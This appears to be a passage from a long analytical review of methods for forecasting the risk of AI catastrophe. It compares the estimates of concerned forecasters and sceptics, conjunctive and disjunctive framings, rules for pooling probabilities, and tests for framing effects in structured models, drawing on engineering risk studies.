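| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |
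| AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' at 0.1%, because many sceptics already doubted that AI would want to kill everyone, or could do so by 2100. News about lethal technology, by contrast, mattered to sceptics, who thought killing every human would be very hard, but the median concerned participant would stay at 25% whatever the news.

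Rosenberg and colleagues report no overlap between the two groups' top questions, except that each group was interested in whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. This is slightly too strong, because they ranked the questions only by raw value of information. When the questions are ranked by percentage of the maximum value, the METR question comes second for the sceptics and near the top for the concerned group. With 11 people in each group, most of the sceptics' ranking could also be due to chance.

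The questions about experts changing their minds score well because a change of mind could reflect any evidence that might turn up. They show whom each group trusts, but not what the groups disagree about. If superforecasters became worried in 2030, most sceptics would assume there was a good reason, even though they can't say now what it might be.

### Changing the outcome and the deadline

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of outcomes. Six were bad: extinction through human misuse of AI, extinction that AI intends, extinction by accident, the loss of at least half the population, median well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misuse, and median well-being that low because of AI itself.

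| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimates | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The 30% comes from subtracting the sceptics' median for none of these outcomes, 70%, from 100%. Adding their medians for the separate periods instead gives 39.6%, which would make the two groups almost identical. Neither figure is wrong, because medians don't have to add up to 100%.

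The ratio between the groups' forecasts falls with each row, but the gap in percentage points is wider in the second and third rows than in the first. So whether the groups are closer on broader harms this century depends on the scale used. On FRI's logarithmic measure, applied here to the group medians, disagreement rises slightly in the second row, falls to about half its original level in the third, and almost disappears in the fourth.

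How much disagreement a question tree has to explain depends on the outcome its designers choose. If FRI had made its ultimate question "any of six bad outcomes within 1,000 years", the same 22 people would have seemed to agree, but only on the total. The concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100 and 1% on one after 2200, while the sceptics put 7.6% and 20% on those periods. Going by the medians, most of the sceptics' 7.6% came from people surviving with very low well-being, while the concerned group gave most of its probability to extinction. The two groups would still give conflicting advice to a government deciding what to do this decade.

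Asking about each cause of extinction separately showed where the groups disagree more clearly than any indicator did. For extinction through human misuse of AI by 2100, the concerned group's median was 0.5% and the sceptics' was 0.03%, a factor of about 18. For extinction intended by AI itself, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a factor of several hundred. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group), but they disagreed about what it would do after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

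Individual estimates also changed as forecasters reconsidered what the definition of the outcome implied, though the definition itself stayed the same. One sceptic began at 0.1% and later rose to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died much later. The sceptic then lowered the estimate to 0.2%, partly after working out that an economy below $1 trillion would mean the death of about 85% of humanity.

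### When people divide the world differently

In a survey at the end of the project, each group could summarise most of the other's best arguments, which suggests that they didn't disagree simply because they misunderstood each other. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group did list the sceptics' opposing argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

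The survey evidence for this is limited, because FRI quotes only one concerned participant making the argument in the survey. Others made it during the project, and one of them called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success" and their own "default-failure". Carlsmith and Soares have the same dispute over whether futures that nobody has described count as safe. FRI's indicators are poorly suited to settling it because they concern whether particular events will happen.

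One sceptic also answered a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises and got a result about a hundred times lower than their direct estimate of 0.2%. They said they had been rounding up, partly because they disliked forecasting zero, and lowered their direct estimate only to 0.1%. So even within one group, a person's answer could depend heavily on whether they estimated the risk directly or through a series of questions.

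Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups have different worldviews, with sceptics putting less trust in theoretical arguments that have many steps. Another commenter objected that this explanation needs evidence from other subjects, since the concerned group may rely on such arguments only for AI. The objection is fair because the project covered only AI.

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the FRI report, argues in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025) that people often disagree because they think in different "primitives", the basic concepts from which they build their picture of the world. In her example, Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, which affects how well governments handle every crisis, while Bernice thinks about each crisis separately. Questions about two different crises are therefore nearly redundant for Arjun, but Bernice needs both.

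Forecasters can give the same answers to a shared list of questions and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe, because they disagree about how the events depend on each other. Suppose catastrophe happens only if two safeguards both fail, and Arjun and Bernice both give each safeguard a 30% chance of failing. Arjun thinks the safeguards depend entirely on the same institutions, so they fail together or not at all, and he puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Bernice thinks the failures are independent and puts it at 9%.

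| | Arjun | Bernice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 30% | 9% | 21 |
| If the first safeguard fails | 100% | 30% | 70 |
| If it holds | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap has a 30% chance of becoming 70 points and a 70% chance of disappearing, which averages to the 21 points the forecasters started with. A question about either safeguard therefore does not change the gap on average. The forecasters already agree about how likely each safeguard is to fail. They disagree only about whether the safeguards fail together, and the list has no question about that.

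Hickman proposes that people exchange whole decompositions. Arjun and Bernice would each put probabilities on the other's tree as well as their own, then discuss whether they disagree about particular probabilities, how much each question matters, or how the questions are related. If Bernice filled in a tree with a node for institutional competence, she would have to say how strongly it affects each safeguard, and both would see the source of their dispute.

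The exchange would take more work than a shared list, and it might change people's estimates as well as reveal them. Hickman describes someone who first puts an outcome at 10%, then estimates its probability with and without a related event and calculates 13% from the two. She regards the new figure as a clearer statement of the person's view. The change could equally be a framing effect, since the person has learned nothing about the world in between. FRI's method hides such shifts because it makes the branches average to the original figure, while Hickman collects both conditional estimates and treats the inconsistency as information.

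## Should estimates from competing framings be averaged?

Suppose a forecaster works through a list like Carlsmith's, where catastrophe happens only if every premise holds, and gets a 5% chance of catastrophe. She then works through a list like Soares's, where we survive only if every condition holds, and gets a 20% chance of survival, which implies an 80% chance of catastrophe. She might average the two estimates, which would be a form of pooling: combining several probabilities for one event into a single number by a stated rule.

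One person gave both answers, 5% and 80%, about the same event and from the same evidence, so she has contradicted herself. She has to work out what she believes, which may not be halfway between the two. An average would make sense if 5% and 80% were the risks under two rival hypotheses and she didn't know which was true. It could also make sense if the numbers came from two people who knew different things.

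### Pooling 5% and 80%

The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 42.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used on his survey. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, and 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, so

pooled odds = √(1/19 × 4) ≈ 0.459

pooled probability = 0.459 / 1.459 ≈ 31%

With either rule, she can give one framing more weight than the other:

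| Weight on the conjunctive and disjunctive framings | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 24% | 13% |
| Equal | 42.5% | 31% |
| 1 to 3 | 61% | 58% |

The rules differ most when one of the probabilities is close to zero. If her first answer had been 0.05% instead of 5%, the equal-weight arithmetic mean would be 40%, hardly lower than before, while the geometric mean of odds would drop to 4%.

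The main formal argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether a forecaster pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The odds triple for each estimate, which raises 5% to 14% and 80% to 92%. The geometric mean of odds is then 58% in either order, but the arithmetic mean gives 69% if the forecaster pools first and 53% if she updates first. Statisticians call this property of the geometric mean external Bayesianity.

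For framing, a more important advantage of the arithmetic mean is that splitting an outcome doesn't change its total probability. Suppose the 5% estimate consists of 4.9% for a takeover by AI and 0.1% for human misuse of AI, and the 80% estimate consists of 10% and 70%. The arithmetic means of the parts are 7.45% and 35.05%, which add up to 42.5% as before. Pooling the three outcomes geometrically means taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Catastrophe then gets 18%, although it got 31% as a single outcome and neither estimate has changed. Someone who adopts the geometric mean to escape framing effects therefore introduces another one. Under this rule, splitting catastrophe into more kinds never raises its pooled probability, and splitting survival never lowers catastrophe's.

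### Rival hypotheses about the world

Bayesian model averaging takes the arithmetic mean of the estimates, weighting each by the probability that its hypothesis is true, as in the coin toss between a 3% and a 33% chance of extinction. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 80% if a single serious AI failure would be fatal, and 5% if people could recover from most failures. If the two hypotheses are equally probable and no others are possible, the overall risk is 42.5%.

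The weights change with evidence. Suppose a dangerous AI system escapes its developer's control, and the forecaster gives governments a 60% chance of responding effectively if most failures are recoverable and a 20% chance if they aren't. An effective response shifts her weights to 3 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis and lowers the overall risk to 24%. A poor response shifts them to 1 to 2 and raises the risk to 55%. These figures assume that the response doesn't also change the risk under each hypothesis. The arithmetic mean in the earlier example gave inconsistent results after new evidence because its weights stayed fixed, and updating the weights along with the estimates removes the inconsistency.

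Two framings can't automatically be averaged as rival hypotheses, because rival hypotheses have to exclude each other. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, could all come true in a world where Soares's conditions all fail. Before averaging, someone has to state what each framing assumes about the world and check that the two sets of assumptions exclude each other.

### Is survival the conjunctive event?

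Soares thinks that most possible outcomes are ruinous and only a narrow path leads to safety, so many things must go right for humanity to survive. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, one of the main reasons for this view is that many groups are working on AGI and any one of them might cause a catastrophe. To end the danger, someone would have to build an aligned AGI and quickly use it to stop the others.

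The number of developers matters a lot if nobody can recover from a failure. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. If defenders could stop nine out of ten such systems, the chance that at least one gets past them would be about 10%. The two framings therefore differ partly on the empirical question of how well defence works.

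Soares doesn't claim that survival requires every one of his conditions. Some can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution would reduce the need for coordination between countries. Humanity might also avoid the alignment problem altogether, for example by learning to emulate human brains before it builds AGI, though he doubts this will happen.

The MTAIR team's article also gives the case against Soares. Humanity never had a clear path to complete safety from earlier threats, and a list of necessary conditions tends to leave out the possibility of muddling through. The article warns of "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a predicted disaster. Listeners may mistake a warning that disaster will happen unless people act for a forecast that it will happen. The article's example is the Cold War, in which bitter rivals avoided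 nuclear war, while Soares's is the response to the pandemic. Each example favors the side that chose it, and a single case can't show how governments usually behave.

The MTAIR team thought people should be uncertain about the framing itself, so it wanted a disjunctive model to compare with Carlsmith's. It also suggested replacing the yes-or-no premise about whether alignment is hard with a range of difficulties, each with its own chance of success. Using a range seems more useful than averaging two finished estimates, because people with opposite framings could give their own estimates for the same difficulties, which would show whether they disagree about how hard the problem is or about what happens when it is hard.

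### When the numbers come from different people

Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you don't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example and argues for the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the experts has the correct probability, because the experts then represent two rival hypotheses. It is also the safer rule when someone might be badly mistaken. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in a million, which would make the bridge look safe, but few people would cross it after hearing both estimates.

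Usually, though, each expert has only part of the relevant information. If the second engineer has just inspected the foundations and the first has only seen a photograph, the second engineer's tiny probability reflects most of the information, yet the arithmetic mean nearly ignores it. On forecasting questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds has tended to score somewhat better than the arithmetic mean. Those questions mostly resolve within months or a few years, so the result may not hold for AI catastrophe, where nobody can check whether the most confident forecasters are the best informed.

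Neither average is right if the experts have entirely separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that alone would justify 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, while any average of the two estimates is 80%.

### One person with two answers

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, develop a method for reconciling a person's contradictory probabilities. They compare the problem to surveying. A surveyor's measurements of angles and distances never fit together perfectly, so the surveyor assumes that each contains some error and looks for the consistent map that fits them best. Likewise, Lindley and his colleagues assume that a person has a coherent set of probabilities in mind, and that each stated probability is one of these plus some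 error.

In one example, someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening. The second answer implies a 70% chance that it will happen. If the two answers have independent and equally large errors, the best estimate is close to the average of their log-odds, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of their odds and gives a probability of 65%.

The method can also combine a direct guess with an estimate calculated from conditional ones. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of a major energy crisis within ten years. The same person thinks the chance is 50% if effective new solar technology appears and 80% if it doesn't, and gives the technology an even chance of appearing. These answers imply a 65% chance of a crisis. Because the 65% averages two judgments whose errors partly cancel, Lindley and colleagues give it twice the weight of the direct guess, for a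 combined estimate of 67%.

The result has three times the precision (one divided by the variance of the error) of the direct guess. But this assumes that the errors are independent, and someone who overlooks a cause of energy crises will probably overlook it in every answer. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, the reconciled answer is still 67%, but its precision is only 1.5 times that of the direct guess. Lindley and colleagues took this to suggest that correlations usually affect the precision much more than the answer.

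The forecaster with answers of 5% and 80% can't rely on that, because her result depends heavily on the weights. Reasonable-looking weights gave anything from 13% to 61%. The energy answers were only five points apart, so changing the weights could not have moved their average by more than five points.

Lindley and colleagues proposed a way to choose the weights. They asked one man for the probabilities of various causes of his own death, with a range around each answer. They weighted each answer in inverse proportion to the square of its range's width, so answers with narrower ranges counted for more. Suppose the forecaster gives a range of 2% to 12% around her 5%, and a range of 50% to 94% around her 80%. On the log-odds scale, the second range is about 1.4 times as wide as the first, so the first answer gets about twice the weight, and the pooled estimate is 18%.

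This weighting is less arbitrary than choosing 3 to 1 by intuition, but framing can still affect her estimate. The studies of imprecise probabilities found that the way a question is split also moves people's ranges, so a narrow range can still be in the wrong place.

### Averaging can remove too much

The method treats errors as random, but framing probably biases estimates in a known direction. Reluctance to give high probabilities lowers one estimate of catastrophe and raises the other, so averaging the two looks like a good way to cancel the errors.

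Averaging the two framings cancels their opposing effects, but it can also remove much of a person's opinion. Suppose someone gives 80% to each of six conditions for catastrophe and each of six conditions for avoiding it. The two lists then imply a 26% and a 74% chance of catastrophe, which average to 50%. The average would also be 50% if she gave each condition 50%, or any other set of numbers that was the same for both lists. It depends only on how much more confident she is about one list than the other.

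The forecaster with answers of 5% and 80% can do better by looking at the futures that neither list describes. If each list really guarantees its outcome, her 5% for catastrophe and 20% for survival leave 75% for these futures. Call the share of them that end in catastrophe *r*. Then

P(catastrophe) = 5% + r × 75%

Carlsmith's framing sets *r* close to 0, and Soares's disjunctive framing sets it close to 1. A weighted arithmetic mean of the two sets *r* to the weight on Soares's framing, so equal weights give 0.5 and weights of 3 to 1 in favor of Carlsmith's give 0.25. A forecaster who picks a weight is therefore unknowingly picking a value of *r*, which applies to three-quarters of all futures and which she could have estimated directly.

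For example, she might decide that in 50 of the 75 points, people contain a dangerous system after serious damage, with a 10% risk that something worse follows. In the other 25, they never regain control, and the risk is 60%. Her total is then 5 + 5 + 15 = 25%. This is close to the result of the 3-to-1 weights, but now a critic can object to a particular judgment, such as the 10%. Dividing the 75 points differently might still give a different total, because each new question can have its own framing effect.

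Lindley and colleagues considered the objection that people could resolve their own contradictions however seemed best to them. They replied that an explicit model shows what information a person needs to do so rationally. They also admitted that people may find it very hard to supply some of the inputs their method needs, such as the sizes of the errors and how they are related. Someone whose answers are as far apart as 5% and 80% should probably reconsider them before using any formula.

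Even a perfect reconciliation would recover only what the person believes. Lindley and colleagues reconcile the answers of 60% and 30% to 65%, but they calculate that an observer who knew the person was a good judge of such events might reasonably raise the estimate to 77%. No record exists that would show how well anyone judges the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Asking the same person again

If a person's answers vary at random from one day to the next, averaging several of them should reduce the noise. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) compares this with averaging across people, and its theory describes two extreme cases.

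When people base their answers on separate information, averaging more of them separates true statements from false ones more reliably. With enough people, nearly every statement that averages above 50% will be true, and nearly every statement below 50% will be false. But the average is too close to 50%, since a statement that averages 70% may be almost certainly true.

In the second case, the answers come from one underlying judgment and differ only by random error, as when a person answers the same question several times. The average of many such answers will be close to that judgment, even if the judgment is wrong. If the person's opinion is 20% and the evidence supports 5%, averaging a thousand answers will still give about 20%.

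Ariely and colleagues cite earlier results that fit both cases. When people had different knowledge, averaging more of their estimates, from 1 person up to 21, better separated true from false. Going from 1 person to 60 did little for separation when everyone had the same information, but it improved calibration (how closely events given a 70% chance come to happening 70% of the time). In the new experiment in *The Effects of Averaging*, people answered general knowledge questions at two different times. Averaging two people's answers helped more than averaging one person's two answers, as the theory predicted. Averaging across two to six people was enough for a substantial improvement.

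Averaging helps less when the errors are more strongly correlated. If two answers have equally large errors with a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + ρ)/2. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between one person's two answers and 0.2 between two people's answers. Averaging then reduces the typical error by about 5% in the first case and 23% in the second. These correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for estimates of AI catastrophe.

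Answering under a second framing might help more than answering the same question again, because a new list brings up considerations the person had overlooked. People also remember their earlier answers and reasoning when a question is repeated, as Lindley and colleagues point out. But a general knowledge question about, say, the populations of two countries has one natural wording, and most of the variation in the answers may well be noise, whereas the gap between 5% and 80% is mostly due to the lists.

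### Weighting people by their coherence

Coherence weighting gives more weight to people whose answers are more consistent with the rules of probability. An analyst checks this by asking each person related questions and comparing the answers. The method is attractive for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe because the analyst doesn't need to know the outcome.

One way to weight forecasters is to adapt the precision weights of Lindley and colleagues, using the gap between a person's two answers as a measure of their error. Suppose one forecaster gets 5% with Carlsmith's list and 8% with Soares's, while another gets 5% and 80%. The second forecaster's gap is nearly nine times as wide on the log-odds scale, and precision weights fall with the square of the error, so the first would get about 74 times the weight. Four answers are far too few to justify that difference. An analyst would need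 many related questions from each person, or a limit on how unequal the weights can be.

The choice of questions also matters, because people can too easily make their probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, as in Ding and Feldman's replication. Consistency between estimates made under two different lists is harder to fake, but a person who remembers the first answer can adjust the second to match.

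Coherent people can also be wrong. Lindley and colleagues distinguish coherence from calibration with the example of a weather forecaster who says "two-thirds" on days when it rains half the time. This forecaster is poorly calibrated but could be perfectly coherent. Similarly, the consistency of Carlsmith's versions is no reason to prefer his 5% to the higher figure he gave later. Coherence weighting is more promising for removing careless answers than for choosing between careful people who disagree.

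### The weights in the Analytica model

Users of the MTAIR team's Analytica model of Carlsmith's premises weight their own probabilities against those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and two kinds of outside-view argument against each other. They also choose how much Carlsmith's decomposition counts relative to the outside view. The team fixed the outside view's weight at 1, so a user who enters 3 makes the decomposition count three times as much. If the decomposition gives 5% and the outside view gives 20%, an ordinary weighted average is about 9% with that setting and 12.5% with equal weights.

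According to the workshop comment under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the PIBBSS fellows wanted more weight on the outside view than the model gave it by default, and suggested a ratio of 1 to 1. They pointed out that financial markets weren't behaving as though AI was about to transform the world, and that few people outside the field had closely examined the arguments for risk, especially those about the difficulty of alignment. They also thought the Fermi paradox was more consistent with civilisations destroying themselves than with an AI takeover, presumably because a successful AI might spread and become visible.

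These are reasons to trust Carlsmith's decomposition less, but they don't support a 1 to 1 weighting in particular. The point about markets dates from around 2023, so anyone using it now would have to check the markets again. The lack of outside scrutiny makes the 5% less reliable without suggesting what the right number is. A user who moves weight to the outside view has to supply that number, and it could be higher than 5%. The comparison with humans displacing other species might well raise the estimate.

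The fellows thought that Carlsmith's framing leaned towards optimism, but that switching to one in which survival requires several things to go right would only replace one bias with another. They wanted a balance between the two. The model can't provide this because its weights apply to a single conjunctive chain and some general comparisons.

### Duplicate and missing framings

An equal-weight average also depends on how many framings someone has written down. If the forecaster adds Carlsmith's three-premise version, which also gives about 5%, the average of her three estimates falls from 42.5% to 30%. If she instead adds a second list of conditions for survival that gives 80%, the average rises to 55%. She has learned nothing about AI in either case. The MTAIR team makes a similar point, that arguments in general nearly always share assumptions, so counting them shows little.

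Lindley and colleagues' method can correct for this because it allows for correlated errors. If all three estimates are equally precise and the errors in the two conjunctive ones have a correlation of 0.9, the pair should get 51% of the weight instead of two-thirds. The average is then 41.5%, almost the same as before the duplicate was added. Lindley and colleagues thought that most people would struggle to judge the correlation and suggested asking only for upper and lower limits. With correlations from 0.5 to 1, the pair would get between 57% and 50% of the weight and the average would be between 37% and 42.5%, so rough limits are enough to prevent most of the double counting.

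Nothing comparable exists for a framing that nobody has proposed. The forecaster could reserve 20% of the weight for it and divide the rest equally between her two lists, but she would still have to guess the probability of catastrophe it would produce. The average would be 34% if that probability were 0% and 54% if it were 100%. Leaving the framing out has the same effect as assuming a probability of 42.5%.

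## How can one test whether a model has removed a framing effect or hidden it?

Testing whether a structured method has removed a framing effect requires changing the structure as well as the framing. Suppose one group of forecasters reads a list of what must go wrong for an AI catastrophe to happen, and another reads a list of what must go right to prevent the same catastrophe. Both groups then estimate probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Their results might agree closely because they answered the same six questions. But if those premises make people's estimates too low, they do so in both groups, and comparing the groups won't reveal it.

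### Where a framing choice can go unnoticed

A diagram shows the nodes its author chose but not the ones they rejected or never thought of. A diagram of Carlsmith's premises, for example, would not show that the speed of AI progress could have been a node.

A reader can easily see where the modeller split a node into yes and no, but less easily how the split affects the estimate. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, moderately difficult or very hard, and the risk of catastrophe in those cases is 1%, 10% and 70%. The total risk is 27%. A yes-or-no node must group the moderate case with one of the others, and the total stays at 27% as long as people average correctly within each group. If the moderate case counts as "hard" and people picture only the very hard one, they will get 47%. If it counts as "not hard" and they picture only the easy one, they will get 24%.

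Readers can easily overlook the assumption behind a missing arrow because nothing on the page marks it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Nuclear engineers have treated dependence as a separate problem. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams analysed dependent failures in the same reactor system.

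A model with no branch for other routes to catastrophe implicitly sets their probability, the leak probability, to zero. The median leaves out people who declined to give numbers, such as the reviewers who rejected Carlsmith's decomposition. If the final figure is an average over several framings, a reader can't recover the weights from it.

### Changing the numbers and changing the graph

The usual way to check a model is a parameter sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes the probabilities and sees how much the output changes. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) describes the simplest version, which varies one probability at a time. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, extended the method to several probabilities at once. Their technique finds the smallest change to the model that would produce a given result.

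Sensitivity analysis can show how much a small change in one input affects a network's output. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011) gives an example in which someone sees smoke but hears no report of people leaving the building. The chance of a fire is 25% if smoke appears without a fire 1% of the time, and 50% if that happens 0.3% of the time. Some earlier experiments had suggested that errors in the inputs hardly affect a network's output, but *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* describes that evidence as inconclusive.

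In a structural sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the graph, for example by adding a node, removing an arrow, moving the threshold between yes and no, or replacing an AND gate with an OR gate. Analysts do this less often because people then have to supply any new probabilities the changed graph needs.

The earlier example of a shared cause shows why the first kind of analysis can't replace the second. A modeller left out how hard alignment is, multiplied a 50% chance of misaligned deployment by a 40% chance that correction fails, and got 20%, when the right answer was 29%. Varying the 40% between 30% and 50% gives results from 15% to 25%, and varying the 50% between 40% and 60% gives 16% to 24%. Both ranges miss 29%. Raising both numbers to the top of their ranges gives 30%, but the analyst has no reason to prefer that combination, because the model contains no number for the connection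 between the two events.

The analyst could also reach 29% by raising the chance of failed correction to 58%. That would fix this answer but make another one wrong, because the true overall chance of failed correction is 40%.

Hydrologists have run into this problem with real data. *The importance of alternative conceptual models for simulation of concentrations* compared models of the same aquifer system based on quite different interpretations of the geology. After calibration, the models predicted similar water pressures, because calibration can make up for a wrong structure by giving the parameters wrong values. But they predicted very different groundwater ages and concentrations of tracer chemicals, which had not been used for calibration.

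*Model uncertainty* (2005) went further and ran a separate parameter analysis on each of three groundwater models. The uncertainty ranges differed widely between models, again mostly for types of data not used in the calibration. A team with only one of those models would have reported a range from which readers could learn little about the other two.

Forecasting AI catastrophe is an extreme case of predicting something nobody has data on. Two models could fit every benchmark score and every minor incident so far and still give very different probabilities of a takeover.

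A modeller can turn some structural questions into numerical ones by adding a leak that starts at zero, or an arrow that starts with no effect, and then varying it. Barrett and Baum's idea of giving each combination of gates its own probability works this way. This method only covers alternatives that somebody has thought of.

### Measuring the framing gap

The framing gap is the difference in log-odds between the answers people give after a conjunctive description of an event and after a disjunctive one. If *p*_C is the probability of catastrophe from the conjunctive description and *p*_D is the probability from the disjunctive one, then

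framing gap = ln[*p*_D / (1 − *p*_D)] − ln[*p*_C / (1 − *p*_C)]

The forecaster who got 5% from one list and 80% from the other has a gap of ln 76, or about 4.3, because the second odds are 76 times the first. On this scale, going from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as going from 50% to 91%, because both multiply the odds by about ten. The size of the gap also stays the same if everyone reports the chance of survival instead of catastrophe.

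Both groups must estimate the same outcome, including any way it could happen that isn't on their list. Otherwise part of the gap between their estimates will come from futures that neither list describes.

A structured method reduces framing sensitivity if the gap shrinks when comparable people use it. A proper test needs four groups, with people assigned at random. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

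| | Conjunctive description | Disjunctive description | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People estimate the risk directly | 8% | 20% | 1.06 |
| People build a network and use its result | 10% | 14% | 0.38 |

Here the network removes nearly two-thirds of the gap. The participants in the bottom row have to build their own networks from the description they read. If the organisers gave both groups the same finished network, the gap might disappear only because the organisers had chosen the framing for everyone.

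A method that led everybody to answer 50% would also leave no gap between the groups. The organisers therefore need to check that people's answers still respond to evidence, for instance by giving half of each group an extra fact that should change their estimates.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, so that if they centre on 1%, about two-thirds fall between 0.14% and 7%. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the change in the gap would be 0.8, larger than the change in the table. For an 80% chance of detecting that change, each group would need about 280 people. The experiment would need fewer people if each person saw both descriptions, but they could then make their two answers match.

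### Five tests

Smaller tests can show where a framing effect enters a particular model.

One test is to ask one group for the chance that a premise is true and a comparable group for the chance that it is false, then add the two averages. If they are 40% and 45%, the total is 15 points short of 100%. The analyst has to do this before entering the numbers in a network, where each row of a yes-or-no table always adds up to 100% because the second entry is just 100% minus the first. Most people's answers to the simple version also add up to about 100%, as support theory predicts, so it is better to have the second group think through what would make the premise false before they answer.

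Another test is to split a node, or merge two. Suppose people judge a premise at 0.6. The analyst replaces it with two parts that together mean the same thing, and a new group judges the first part at 0.7 and the second, given the first, also at 0.7. The product is 0.49. Matching the original 0.6 would take about 0.77 for each part. If the whole chain had given 10%, this split would lower it to 8.2%. If the two parts add a requirement missing from the original premise, the lower answer is correct, so someone has to check the wording first.

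An analyst can also add a leak. Take a model that puts catastrophe at 10%, and suppose there is a 5% chance that catastrophe happens by an unlisted route if it doesn't happen by a listed one:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145

The estimate rises from 10% to 14.5%. The same leak would raise a 50% estimate to 52.5% and a 1% estimate to about 6%, so leaving it out matters most when a model's estimate is low. In a model where survival needs several things to go right, the leak is the chance of surviving even though one of them goes wrong. A 5% leak then lowers an 80% estimate of catastrophe to 76%. If the forecaster with answers of 5% and 80% adds a 5% leak to each of her lists, her framing gap falls from 4.3 to 3.4.

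The 5% is still a guess. The analyst can test whether people guess too low by deleting a known route from half the respondents' copies of the model. If people with the full model think that route adds 4 percentage points to the risk, the others' leak should go up by about 4 points. People who judged the pruned fault tree for a car raised their estimates for unlisted causes by far too little.

Reversing the order of the questions tests conditional reasoning. In the shared-cause example, people can start with deployment and multiply 0.5 by a 0.58 chance that correction then fails. They can also start with correction and multiply 0.4 by a 0.725 chance that developers have deployed a misaligned system, given that correction would fail. Both products are 0.29, so if a group gets different results from the two orders, something is wrong with its conditional probabilities. The test doesn't catch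 people who ignore the connection altogether, because they multiply 0.5 and 0.4 in either order and get 0.2 both times instead of 0.29.

The most demanding test is to have separate teams build the model. The organisers give each team the same evidence and the same definition of the catastrophe, and keep the teams apart until they have finished. Each team then fills in the other's structure as well as its own:

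| | First team's structure | Second team's structure |
|---|---|---|
| First team's probabilities | 3% | 12% |
| Second team's probabilities | 4% | 15% |

In this invented case, the estimate changes about fourfold with a different structure and by a third at most with different people. Without the exchange, the organisers would have seen only the two estimates, 3% and 15%, and couldn't have known whether the teams disagreed about the facts or had divided up the question differently.

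### What happened when separate teams did the same analysis

Engineers have tried something close to this. In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven European teams analysed the risks of one ammonia storage plant. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the results. Six of the teams estimated how often various accidents would happen. The teams then agreed on some basic facts about the plant and calculated again. These are four of the eleven accidents:

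| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After agreeing on basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The arm for unloading a truck breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the original disagreement was about what the question meant. The teams had assumed that the 10-inch pipe was anywhere from 10 to 900 metres long, and that it was in use for anything from a few hours a year to all the time. Once they were estimating the same event, they nearly agreed. A study of AI risk would have the same problem, even without a framing effect, if one team counted a brief loss of control and another counted only extinction.

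Lauridsen and colleagues report that the remaining estimates mostly differed by one or two orders of magnitude, except those for the truck's unloading arm. This summary is somewhat generous, because their own figures show that estimates for four of the eleven accidents still differed by more than a factor of 100. The estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team raised its figure about 600-fold.

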